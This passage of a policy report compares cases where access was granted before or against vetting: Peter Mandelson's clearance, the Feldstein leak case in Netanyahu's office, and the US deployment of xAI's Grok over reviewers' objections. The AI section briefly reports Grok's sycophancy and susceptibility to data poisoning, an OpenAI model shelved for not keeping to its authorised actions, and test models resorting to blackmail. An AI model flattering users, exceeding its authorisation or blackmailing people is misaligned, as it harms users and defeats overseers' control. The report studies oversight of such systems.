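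That had still not happened when Mandelson arrived in Washington. The firm's clients included Chinese-owned TikTok and the American technology company Palantir. LBC reports that Mandelson was unhappy with the price he was offered for his shares and later complained that the buyers should "pull their fingers out".

Thornberry said in November, after the government published a third volume of papers, that Mandelson had kept consulting Global Counsel's staff while ambassador, let them advise on speeches and held unrecorded meetings with Palantir. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), she asked which meetings the Foreign Office had kept him out of and what information it had withheld from him. If her account is right, the arrangements for his business interests were loose. The security mitigations may have been stricter, but the government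 has published nothing that shows this.

Little (2026) wrote on 5 November that the police had agreed that the government could release some documents they had previously asked it to hold back, and that others would have to wait until publication could not harm the investigation.

### The suspended power and the Fulford review

On 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to depart from UKSV's recommendations. It later extended the suspension to every department, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a government letter of 2 June. Candidates for politically appointed diplomatic posts must now pass vetting before the government announces them.

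The second change addresses what went wrong more directly. If Mandelson had been vetted before the government announced his appointment, a refusal would have meant losing a candidate and perhaps some private embarrassment. The Foreign Office could have weighed UKSV's concerns without a nominee waiting to leave for Washington.

The suspension removes the disputed power, but unless UKSV changes its advice, some of the people whom the Foreign Office would have cleared each year will now be refused. Robbins was "very worried" about the suspension and feared a system that turned away capable people with complicated lives. He had a professional interest in defending his old department's freedom, but the problem he described is real. UKSV could reduce it by recommending approval with risk management more often, after asking the department what measures it can take. Officials further from the minister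 who wants the appointment would then make the same judgement.

The Foreign Affairs Committee also wanted Parliament to hold a compulsory hearing with each political appointee to head an embassy, and to have a veto. At a public hearing, MPs might have questioned Mandelson about Epstein and Global Counsel, the subjects that caused the trouble, but they could not have examined UKSV's findings, which they would not have been allowed to see.

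The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) describes the government's reply of 16 October. When ministers propose someone directly for a post, the Foreign Office's permanent under-secretary will now see the name, and the department will search public sources for potential risks, discuss them with the candidate and advise ministers. The government also welcomed a conversation about closer scrutiny before appointment, but did not accept a veto. It did not answer the committee's recommendations about vetting, and deferred to a review by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge.

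Starmer had announced that review on 20 April. The UK government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) calls it a "short review" of the vetting system and the lessons of the Mandelson case. Jarvis told Parliament that it would cover cases where departments had set aside UKSV's recommendations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Fulford is to report to the cabinet secretary and the security minister, and the government has promised to publish a summary.

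In October Thornberry said she did not understand the delay and asked for a publication date. The government appears not to have published the summary by early December 2026, more than seven months after Starmer announced the review. Departments' power to go against UKSV's advice is due to stay suspended until Fulford finishes.

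## The Israeli prime minister's office, 2024: an aide who worked without clearance

Eli Feldstein briefed military correspondents for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office during the Gaza war, although the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had refused him a clearance. In November 2024 prosecutors charged him with leaking secret intelligence, after the German newspaper *Bild* published the contents of a captured Hamas document. He denies the charges, and no court has reached a verdict.

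Feldstein went on working without clearance after he was refused it. Nobody in Jerusalem seems to have decided to overrule the refusal, whereas in London the Foreign Office had to depart from the vetting officers' advice before Peter Mandelson could have his clearance.

### A refusal that ended his salary but not his work

The Shin Bet decides whether candidates are suitable for classified posts, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Watching the watchmen*. Eliezer Feldstein had been a spokesman in the army and then for Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu aide Eliezer Feldstein suspect in leaking document to harm hostage deal* reports that he joined the prime minister's media team soon after the war began in October 2023.

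The fullest account of the aide's employment is *PM spokesperson given full access despite being denied security clearance*, from the Israeli news site Ynet. It does not name him, but the details match Feldstein's case. Yossi Shelley, the director-general of the Prime Minister's Office, first hired him. Tzachi Braverman, Netanyahu's chief of staff, then asked for him to move to the "Aquarium", the area where the prime minister works. That job required a high-level clearance, and he failed the vetting. His formal employment ended on 1 April 2024.

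Nobody seems to have published the date of the refusal. Ynet's *'Qatargate'* cites a Channel 13 report that the government stopped paying Feldstein in April 2024 because the Shin Bet had turned him down, so the refusal probably came in the first six months of the war. The only public explanation comes from Feldstein, who told the broadcaster Kan in December 2025 that he had been open about using drugs, according to *Eli Feldstein*, an online biography.

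Netanyahu's side does not dispute that Feldstein was refused clearance. The prime minister's spokesman, Omer Dostri, told Channel 12 that Feldstein "failed the security clearance and left", then kept briefing journalists "on his own accord", Israel National News reported. Feldstein rejected this account. Ynet's sources also contradicted it, saying that Feldstein continued to work under Braverman and that the office tried for months to hire him as a paid consultant, which it would be unlikely to do for someone who had left and was acting on his own.

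Netanyahu's party, Likud, later gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in JNS's *Likud denies Feldstein served as Netanyahu spokesman*. It said that after Feldstein's first job ended, he worked as an external adviser to the National Public Diplomacy Directorate, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office. If so, he had not left for security purposes. Ynet's sources said that nobody ever finalised a consultant's contract, so the arrangement may have been informal.

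Feldstein still needed an income. Gil Birger, an Israeli businessman, said in recordings broadcast by Kan that he had passed money to Feldstein from Jay Footlik, an American lobbyist for Qatar, The Jerusalem Post reported. Birger said Footlik was the real employer and that he himself had only helped with a tax matter. Footlik has reportedly said he did not know he was hiring someone from the Prime Minister's Office. But his contract with Qatar required him to check whether subcontractors in the region had other jobs or conflicts of interest, according to *Qatargate*, an investigation by the Israeli journalism organisation Shomrim.

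Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas at the time, and a salary from its lobbyist is the kind of foreign influence that vetting is meant to find. Police have been investigating the Qatari payments as a separate case, though none of this shows that Qatar obtained secrets. Taking Feldstein off the payroll while he kept doing the work may have increased the risk, because he then had a reason to look for money elsewhere and no regular employer to whom he had to declare it.

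### The bunker, the transcripts and the telephone calls

According to Ynet, the aide accompanied Netanyahu to sensitive sites during the war, including the air force's command bunker at the military headquarters in Tel Aviv. He also saw classified transcripts of Security Cabinet meetings and joined conference calls on security, some of them with American officials. Ynet does not date each of these, so some may have happened before the Shin Bet refused him clearance.

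Likud replied that Netanyahu was "hardly in contact with" Feldstein and never let him into classified sessions. After the indictment, Dostri said that he had never seen Feldstein in a security discussion, but he had been in his job for only nine months and could not have known what happened in the first months of the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu aide Eli Feldstein indicted for endangering national security* points out that Israeli media have published many pictures of Netanyahu and Feldstein together. The pictures make it hard to believe that the two men barely knew each other, but they do not prove that anyone showed Feldstein secrets. The bunker's entry records, if they exist, would be better evidence.

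It is also unclear who allowed the access. Ynet's sources said Feldstein worked under Braverman, while Feldstein himself called Jonatan Urich, a media adviser to Netanyahu, his direct supervisor. No published document shows that either of them, or Netanyahu, ordered anyone to give him access. There may never have been an order, since staff who saw him working for the prime minister every day could easily have assumed he had a clearance.

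Israel Hayom's *When loyalty replaced judgment* (2025), a commentary that otherwise praises Netanyahu's conduct of the war, calls keeping Feldstein after he failed vetting the "original sin" of the affair. Keeping him may not have been a deliberate decision.

### The Hamas document and *Bild*

The document came from Ari Rosenfeld, a reservist in Military Intelligence. Prosecutors allege that he began passing classified material to Feldstein in June 2024 because he believed the army's information was not reaching Netanyahu, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bild leak defendants Urich, Feldstein, Rosenfeld to respond to charges*. But Israel National News reported that investigators dated the transfer of the Hamas document to April. L'Orient Today's *Netanyahu aide, soldier accused in leak case that shook Israel* reports that prosecutors, in an indictment seen by Reuters, accuse the two men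 of creating a channel that bypassed the accepted protocols for sharing such material.

On 1 September 2024 the army announced that Hamas had murdered six hostages in a tunnel in Rafah. Protests grew, and many Israelis blamed Netanyahu for failing to reach a deal. The document appeared to support his argument that Hamas was the obstacle, because it recommended putting psychological pressure on the hostages' families.

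Feldstein offered the document to Channel 12, but the military censor barred publication. According to Avishai Grinzaig of i24NEWS, who had seen transcripts of the police interviews, Feldstein then asked Urich for contacts abroad. Urich allegedly referred him to Yisrael Einhorn, a former Likud campaign manager. *Bild* published its report on 6 September, and Netanyahu cited it in a cabinet meeting two days later.

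Prosecutors allege that Rosenfeld met Feldstein the next day at the military headquarters and gave him the Arabic original and three other classified documents. Ynet reported in May 2026 that Feldstein messaged Urich and another spokesman that he had collected everything and needed to "bring them to the boss". Feldstein told investigators that he handed the papers to Urich at the Israeli parliament, and that Urich showed him how to scan them with his phone. Urich denies this.

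### Disputed harm and disputed orders

The indictment alleges that the publication "caused severe harm to state security", could have weakened the army's ability to gather intelligence, and even put lives at risk. A magistrates' court had already ruled that the leak might have interfered with efforts to free the hostages, according to JURIST's *Israel court determines military intelligence leak jeopardized hostage rescue operations* (2024). But the court was deciding how much of the investigation to make public, well before any trial. No public account seems to identify a source or an operation that Israel lost, although prosecutors would have good reason to keep such a loss secret.

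Netanyahu insisted in July 2025 that "there was no harm to national security", as Ynet's *Netanyahu aide accused of leaking classified info on Gaza hostages, destroying evidence* reports. Feldstein's father claimed that the document was already public when *Bild* received it. The Times of Israel's *Prosecutors reportedly intend to charge PM's chief of staff* reports that the document was about nine months old and that media reports later indicated *Bild* had distorted it. A memo that old is poor evidence of what Hamas wanted in September 2024. Publishing it could still have shown Hamas which of its computers Israeli intelligence had read, which was Military Intelligence's concern.

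Feldstein could face life in prison on his most serious charge, disclosing secret information with intent to harm state security. The judge who ordered his release to house arrest found little evidence of that intent but believed he knew the leak was illegal, according to The Times of Israel's *Judge orders Netanyahu aide Feldstein to house arrest*. In December 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' appeal against his release. Both rulings concerned detention, and the trial judges may see the evidence differently. Prosecutors themselves say he wanted to shift public debate in Netanyahu's favour, which is not obviously the same as wanting to harm the state.

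In a December 2025 television interview, quoted at length in JNS's *Main suspect in leaked docs case claims Netanyahu knew all*, Feldstein said of Netanyahu, "He knew everything," and claimed that the prime minister stood behind the leak. According to JURIST's *Israel prosecutors indict prime minister's aid for leaking information to German newspaper* (2024), prosecutors had found a message in which Feldstein wrote that "the boss is happy" about the leak, without saying who the boss was. Netanyahu's office says he did not initiate the leak and learned of it from the media.

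Feldstein and Netanyahu each have an interest in their own version of events. Moran Kandelshtein-Haina explains in *On the Prime Minister's Authority to Disclose Confidential Information* (2025) that an Israeli prime minister can decide alone to publish classified information. Proof that Netanyahu approved the leak might therefore help Feldstein in court, but it would also make Netanyahu responsible for a leak that his office says he knew nothing about.

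### The case by December 2026

The attorney general decided in May 2026 to charge Urich as well. Grinzaig reported that the district attorney had wanted to charge Urich only with destroying evidence, because he saw no evidence that Urich had ordered the leak. Urich's lawyers call the case baseless. On 11 June, prosecutors added him to the indictment and asked the court to bar him from the Prime Minister's Office and from any place that might hold secrets. Netael Bandel (2026) reported for Ynet's Hebrew edition that the judge allowed him to keep working with Netanyahu for the time being. On 25 June, the Tel Aviv District Court rejected a request to suspend him.

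In early November The Times of Israel reported that prosecutors intended to charge Braverman as well, on counts of fraud, breach of trust and obstruction of justice. They suspect him of meeting Feldstein secretly at night, warning him about the investigation and saying he could shut it down.

Feldstein, Rosenfeld and Urich have until 15 December 2026 to answer the charges, more than two years after the first indictment. Their lawyers told the court in July that they could not respond without evidence from the Qatar investigation. On 1 December Maariv reported that Rosenfeld's lawyers were trying to have his indictment struck out.

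### Controls at the door and on the document

If Ynet's account is right, Feldstein's access after the refusal bypassed the Shin Bet's decision, so nobody had to reverse it. He had access because he worked informally for people close to Netanyahu and turned up with them, not because he held a clearance.

An expiry date on interim clearances, like the one John Kelly set for White House staff, would not have affected Feldstein, who apparently never held one. He also carried on working after his formal job ended on 1 April 2024.

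A rule requiring officials to record their reasons would have failed too, because it applies to whoever signs a grant of access, and nobody is known to have signed one. Even Mandelson's access before his clearance required somebody to give him a named exemption. Requiring written reasons can also make it more tempting to bypass the process. Braverman could have requested a formal exception under his own name, but he could have the same press officer by doing nothing.

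A check at the door might have kept the aide out, but the guards at the bunker would have needed a current list of cleared people from the Shin Bet, covering consultants and unpaid helpers as well as employees. Rules written only for employees miss people like Urich. Israel normally suspends a civil servant who is indicted, but Urich is not classed as one. The Shin Bet does seem to have some say over entry, because in May 2026 it dropped its objection to letting him into the office.

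It is hard for a guard to refuse someone who arrives with the prime minister. At USAID, the two security officials who reportedly tried to keep DOGE staff out were put on leave. An access list helps a little, because the guard can say the decision is not his, but only if his superiors will back him. Officials could have issued numbered copies of the cabinet transcripts to named people. Feldstein would then have needed someone else's copy, and that person would have been held accountable for it.

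None of this would have prevented the leak of the Hamas document, which Rosenfeld allegedly sent over a social network. He is accused of stealing it, and unlike the aide, he presumably had a clearance, because he worked in Military Intelligence. The army could have limited which files he could open, copy or print, and checked what he carried out of the building. He could still have photographed a screen, but a log of who had opened the file would have given investigators a short list of suspects, and knowing that might have deterred him.

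In a July 2024 audit of cyber protection at the Prime Minister's Office, the State Comptroller of Israel (2024) found that the office's information-protection policy did not cover everything it should and that the director-general had never approved it.

Removing Feldstein in April 2024 might still have prevented the leak, because if Rosenfeld wanted to get material to Netanyahu, he needed someone close to the prime minister. A former spokesman outside the office would have been much less useful. This has little to do with Feldstein's vetting, since past drug use barely predicts whether a press officer will leak a document to help his boss.

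## AI models put to use before testing was finished or against reviewers' advice

Before a US government agency runs a system on its networks, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate (ATO), which is a kind of clearance for software. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration brought Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into government even though reviewers at several agencies had objected to it.

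Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) briefly compared clearance for people with clearance for AI models in a letter of 15 March to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. She wrote that the Pentagon has strict rules for clearing people to see classified information, but that it was unclear whether anyone had evaluated xAI's safeguards before letting Grok into classified systems.

### Who approves software, and on what evidence

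An official who signs an authorization to operate accepts a risk on the agency's behalf. Butler and Douglas's *Authorization to Operate Field Guide*, an introduction for software teams, stresses that the official does so explicitly. The procedure comes from the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by NIST, the government's standards institute. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer decides whether the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation is acceptable.

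The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* (2022) sets out how the Pentagon authorises systems for use. Assessors check a system's security controls, using test results from both the developer and the military, and write a report with findings and recommendations. The authorising official receives this report, a security plan and a list of problems still to be fixed. The official can then grant a full authorization to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, allow an interim authorization to test, or refuse.

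In practice, an ATO with conditions is closer to an interim clearance than an interim authorization to test is, because the system goes into ordinary use while somebody still has work to do on it. The interim authorization to test, despite its similar name, lets a system run so that people can test it. The official can downgrade or revoke any of these approvals at any time, much as an agency can withdraw an interim clearance.

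Officials must record their decisions and make them available to everyone involved with the system. If risks remain, they must tell its operators what could happen. For a system rated high or very high risk, the chief information officer of that part of the department must first state in writing whether they agree with the approval. Tricia Newbold wanted something like this at the White House, where she said her director overruled refusals without answering them.

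The two systems differ most in who decides. Security personnel normally grant interim clearances. The Pentagon's instruction recommends choosing authorising officials from the senior leaders of the organisations that need the software, not only from IT offices, so that they balance the mission against security. Someone who answers for both may well judge better than a security officer who gets blamed only for leaks. But the person judging the software may also be the one who wants it, as when the Foreign Office decided on Peter Mandelson's clearance.

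If a Pentagon-wide committee accepts a system's risk on behalf of the whole department, an organisation that receives the system is not allowed to refuse to deploy it. By contrast, an agency that distrusts another agency's interim clearance can turn the person away.

Security approval can be very slow. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, described a 2017 request that the military had classed as urgent. Officials approved the request in 14 days, and buying, building and testing the system took another 72. The security process then took more than 210 days, about 70 per cent of the total.

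An ATO is also limited because assessors look mainly at security and privacy, such as who can log in and where the data goes. A chatbot could pass and still flatter its users or give them dangerous advice. In that respect, an ATO is more like inspecting the office where somebody will work than vetting the person. Finding out how a model behaves takes separate testing, and most of the dispute over Grok was about that testing.

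### A contract list and a White House instruction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency reviews Grok and other models |
| July 2025 | Grok makes antisemitic posts; a week later the Pentagon gives xAI a contract |
| August 2025 | An official orders Grok back onto a government contract list |
| September 2025 | The General Services Administration announces a deal for all agencies |
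| January 2026 | Hegseth says Grok will reach Pentagon staff that month |
| February 2026 | xAI agrees to the use of Grok in classified systems |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok goes live for Pentagon staff on unclassified work |

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the rest of the government. In the summer of 2025, xAI announced that Grok was on a GSA schedule, a list of contracts from which other agencies can buy. But when GSA made its first big AI deals that August, with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, it left xAI out. FedScoop reported that Grok was still under review, and GSA said it was considering all companies.

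Later that month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, emailed his staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." WIRED obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved for government* quotes it. The email is good evidence that Gruenbaum thought he was carrying out a White House instruction, but it doesn't show who at the White House gave it or whether that person knew why Grok was missing from the schedule.

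The instruction was also about buying, and an agency still has to authorise a chatbot before running it. In September, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could buy Grok for 42 cents. It offered an "upgrade path" to versions that followed the government's security standards for cloud services and the Pentagon's own security levels, which suggests that the basic version did not.

According to Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, GSA's AI safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 before the September deal and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines. If this is right, the deal was not an override, although the team was reviewing a product that the White House had reportedly told GSA to put on sale.

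Agencies could buy Grok for less than a dollar, but it was still missing from USAi, a GSA website where federal employees can experiment with different models. FedScoop noted its absence when the deal was signed, and Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok on flagship AI* attributed it to continuing safety tests.

Advocacy groups objected to the deal. Public Citizen (2025) asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok across the government, arguing that it broke the administration's own AI principles and the office's binding safety guidance.

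### Two findings about the same model

By February 2026, a GSA team that studies AI had sent senior officials a report concluding that Grok 4 was not safe or well-behaved enough for general use across the government, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*. The team called the model "sycophantic", meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear, and said biased data could easily corrupt it.

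This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Grok 4 was suitable. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes a passage of the report that may help explain the difference, attributing Grok's failures to "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". An unguarded configuration is presumably one without added instructions telling the model what to refuse. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* reports that an outside company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses had similarly considered Grok 4 "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security prompting.

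GSA may therefore have thought Grok was acceptable only with protections. That would be mitigation in the usual vetting sense, and it would depend on every agency that bought Grok for 42 cents adding those protections. Alternatively, the second team may have disagreed with the first.

Responding for the agency, Gruenbaum said that GSA evaluated models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on the schedule. He did not identify any errors in the report's findings. He was also the official who had relayed the White House's instruction, so he was defending a decision he had helped push through.

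The reviewers did win on USAi. Officials told staff in early 2026 to add xAI's logo to the site, but the company's model stayed off, largely because of safety concerns, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Visitors saw the logo but could choose only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### Objections inside the Pentagon

Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had declined to pursue any use of Grok. People familiar with that decision told the Wall Street Journal that xAI made it hard to trace Grok's training data, that the model's safety guardrails were weak, and that the company had not done enough adversarial testing.

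In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts of the same size. A week earlier, an update to xAI's Grok had led it to post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). According to Warren's letter, a former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition and lacked the track record that usually leads to such work.

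Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the contracts with all four companies allowed much less time than proper testing and risk assessment usually took. She also said the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office, and she doubted that any of the four models would meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

In a classified review of several models in November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. People familiar with the review told the Journal that it discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Later, the team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson left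 in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. When the paper asked him, he pointed to a post in which he praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations".

Nearly all of this rests on unnamed sources, and the NSA's finding was old. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, eight months after the review, so the agency must have examined an earlier model. An eight-month-old finding about a person would be a stronger basis for refusal, because it would still concern the same person. But the Journal also reported recent testing in which Grok was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the information a model relies on, which is roughly what adjudicators mean by foreign influence.

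Officials judged Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where its faults may even have helped. Few people would have had much reason to object if the Pentagon had limited Grok to that use.

### Replacing Claude

In early 2026, Claude was the only AI model available in the systems that hold the Pentagon's most sensitive work. Anthropic would not let the military use it for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but this could have left those systems with no model, so the Pentagon needed another one. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" terms and had signed an agreement for classified systems by 23 February, a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

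So the Pentagon chose xAI at least partly for the terms it would accept, regardless of what the reviewers thought of its model. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance right now". General Groves overrode his security officers because nobody else could do Oppenheimer's job, but nobody seems to have claimed that Grok was irreplaceable, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time.

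Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied to the reviewers that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future". Neither xAI nor Musk responded to the Journal, and xAI did not respond to Axios.

Warren asked Hegseth in March whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation, and what it had done about the concerns raised by the NSA, GSA and Johnson. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified material. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) listed seven companies, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. A second letter from Warren (2026), dated 6 July, added Oracle as an eighth. She complained that the department had still given no details of the contracts, and asked again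 what testing it did.

The government was also still working out how to test such systems. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a national security memorandum in June, listed standard methods for testing high-security AI among the documents officials had not yet submitted. The Pentagon signed the agreements before those standards existed, though it may have tested Grok by some other method.

It is unclear whether Grok's access to classified networks was an override. A supplier agreement allows deployment, but somebody must still authorise the system, and no public record seems to show who, if anyone, signed an authorisation to operate (ATO) for Grok on those networks. It was an override if an authorising official read the NSA's review and Johnson's memos and approved Grok anyway, but a bypass if staff began using it there without any approval.

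### Testing as a "blocker"

In a 9 January memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth had already told the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, how to weigh such objections (Department of War, 2026). He listed authorizations to operate (ATOs) and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to be eliminated, and ordered officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

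He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute, which presumably includes much of the Pentagon's authority to operate (ATO) procedure.

If a model took 210 days to approve, as the urgent system did in 2017, its maker would probably have replaced it before the military could use it. Soldiers would always be working with an old model, with faults that newer ones may have fixed.

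A SEAD 4 waiver requires an official to find that the benefit of clearing a particular person outweighs a particular concern. Hegseth instead made that judgment for every model in his memorandum, before anyone had tested anything, much as President Trump's January 2025 memorandum gave one reason for clearing everybody on a list. The board could still consider cases one at a time, but Hegseth did not tell it to write down why it waived a requirement.

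Grok reached Pentagon staff much later than Hegseth had planned. The Pentagon had agreed in December to put it on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Hegseth said Grok would go live "later this month", Air University reported. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it went live on 31 August, accredited for sensitive unclassified information. The Department of War suggested using it for tasks such as market research and managing supplies.

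The announcement does not explain the seven-month delay. It probably had little to do with anyone's opinion of Grok, since OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on the same day. The delay may have come from ordinary accreditation work, in which case the process kept working fairly well even though a minister had called it a blocker.

### Developers that test their own models

Developers first decide whether a model is ready for anyone to use. They fund the model, employ most of the people who test it, and choose the release date.

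In 2025 the complaints were mostly about haste. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which describes what a developer tested and found. Fortune (2025) explained that the omission mattered because a developer may need to add safeguards before releasing a model if its tests show that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Without the report, buyers, including the government, had little to check, though its absence doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests.

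In 2026 testers' concerns prevailed in at least two decisions, both at OpenAI. In July the company paused its staff's use of a model built for long tasks, and later let them resume under monitoring. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

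The July case more closely resembles an interim clearance. OpenAI's employees were using the model before anyone outside the company could, and OpenAI withdrew access after a problem emerged. It later restored access under monitoring, much as American adjudicators can attach conditions to a clearance. Internal use also carries risk, because a model that can work for hours on a company's own computers could do harm there even if it never reaches a customer.

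OpenAI had the findings on GPT-6.1 Astra before the release. Losing an October launch must have been expensive, but the company did not have to withdraw a product that millions of people had started to depend on. Keir Starmer's government, by contrast, announced Mandelson's appointment before anyone had vetted him.

These decisions are some evidence that companies sometimes listen to their testers. But a developer also has selfish reasons to hold back a model that might embarrass it, and the cases that become public are not a representative sample. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they have released a model against their testers' advice.

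### A model compared with a candidate

The pressures are much the same for models as for people. The Pentagon wanted Grok most when it was about to lose Claude. Hegseth and OpenAI both set dates before testing was over. Those judging a model were often also its sponsors, as at GSA, under the Pentagon's rules on authorising officials, and in any company that tests its own product.

A model is easier to replace than an official. John Kelly could hardly have kept a second staff secretary in reserve, but the Pentagon says it wants several AI suppliers so that it never depends on one. The usual reasons for having several suppliers are price and convenience, but having alternatives also makes it easier to refuse a model that fails its tests.

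Models are also much easier to examine than people. An investigator can ask Rob Porter's former wives what he did, but cannot put him in an invented crisis to see what he would do next. Testers routinely do this to models. In one set of Anthropic experiments described by Fortune, leading models from several companies often resorted to blackmail when the testers left them few other options. Those situations were artificial, so the results don't show how often a model would behave that way at work, but they still reveal more than a background investigation could about a person.

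Test results go out of date quickly. By the time the Pentagon wanted Grok, xAI had replaced the model that the NSA reviewed. An agency that installs each new model within 30 days has a new model to vet each time. Relying on last year's test is like the White House accepting another agency's clearance without checking what the person has done since.

An official can also set more precise limits on a model than on a person. Grok's accreditation on GenAI.mil covers only unclassified work, and a computer can enforce that limit better than a person who has to remember what not to mention.

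An AI model can be hard to withdraw once it is in use. An authorising official can revoke its authorisation to operate (ATO) immediately, and doing so doesn't ruin a career, as revoking a person's clearance might. But defence officials admitted that removing and replacing Claude would be very difficult, according to Axios. When the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to purge its products, the company sued. In August a federal judge called the designation "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported.

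The biggest difference from interim clearances is that everyone who uses a model on GenAI.mil gets the same model, so a trick that works on it once may work everywhere. The contractors' staff who held interim clearances in 2018 were about 58,000 different people, most of whom were fine. According to the department's figures in Warren's July letter, more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff sent the platform tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, before Grok joined, and set up hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks).

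Rare faults matter when a model is used this heavily. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 prompts (an invented figure). Testers who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but it would happen about 200 times in 20 million prompts. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once beforehand, testers would need to try about 300,000 prompts. Nobody could put that many questions to a human candidate, but testers could put them to a model if they were given enough time.

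## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases the person was already at work, or the choice was already public, before vetting ended.

| Case | Who needed the person or system | Commitment before vetting ended | Who decided | What they recorded | End date on access | Known harm | What happened to objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1943 | General Groves | Five months as director | Groves | A two-sentence order with one reason | None | None shown | They went on investigating him |
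| Fuchs, 1941–1944 | The British and American bomb projects | Work on the British project since 1941 | British officials; Groves accepted their assurance | MI5 notes that stayed in London | None | Bomb design passed to the Soviet Union | Colleagues disregarded an MI5 officer's warning |
| Defence contractors | Companies with government work | Staff start on interim clearances | The Defense Department | A status in its records | The final decision | No public count of leaks | None known |
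| Porter, 2017–2018 | Kelly and the president | Started on inauguration day | Nobody | FBI reports, no decision | None before Kelly's memo | None shown | None known |
| Kushner, 2018 | President Trump | More than a year in post | Kline; Trump reportedly gave an order | One line, according to Newbold | On the interim clearance only | None shown | 14-day suspension for Newbold, on another charge |
| White House list, 2025 | President Trump | Staff hired to start at once | Trump; the Counsel chose the names | One reason for everybody | Six months | None shown | None known |
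| DOGE at USAID, 2025 | The cost-cutting team | Staff already seeking entry | Unclear | Nothing public | Unknown | None shown | Leave for two security officials |
| FBI polygraph waivers, 2025 | Director Patel | At least one aide already at work | Patel | Nothing public | None known | None shown | Complaints filed, outcome unknown |
| Mandelson, 2025 | Keir Starmer | Public announcement and US acceptance | The Foreign Office | The decision; mitigations unpublished | None known | No misuse shown | None known |
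| Feldstein, 2024 | Netanyahu's office | Already on the media team | Nobody known | The Shin Bet's refusal | None | A leak whose harm is disputed | None known |
| Grok, 2025–2026 | The Pentagon and the White House | Contracts and a classified-use agreement | Pentagon and GSA officials | No public authorisation for classified use | None known | None shown | Resignation of Johnson, partly over safety |
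| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | A planned October release | OpenAI | Internal test results | Not released | None shown | Their concerns prevailed |

Every person or system named in the table apparently got at least some of the disputed access, except GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. That proves little by itself, because journalists and legislators mostly investigate access that somebody granted, and they have nothing to investigate when officials quietly turn down a candidate before an announcement.

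Officials who objected took some risk, as Newbold and the two USAID officials found. Approving a clearance could also be risky, since Starmer dismissed Olly Robbins over Mandelson's. But Robbins lost his job more than a year after the decision, while a refusal would have brought him trouble the same week.

### How early commitment changes the decision

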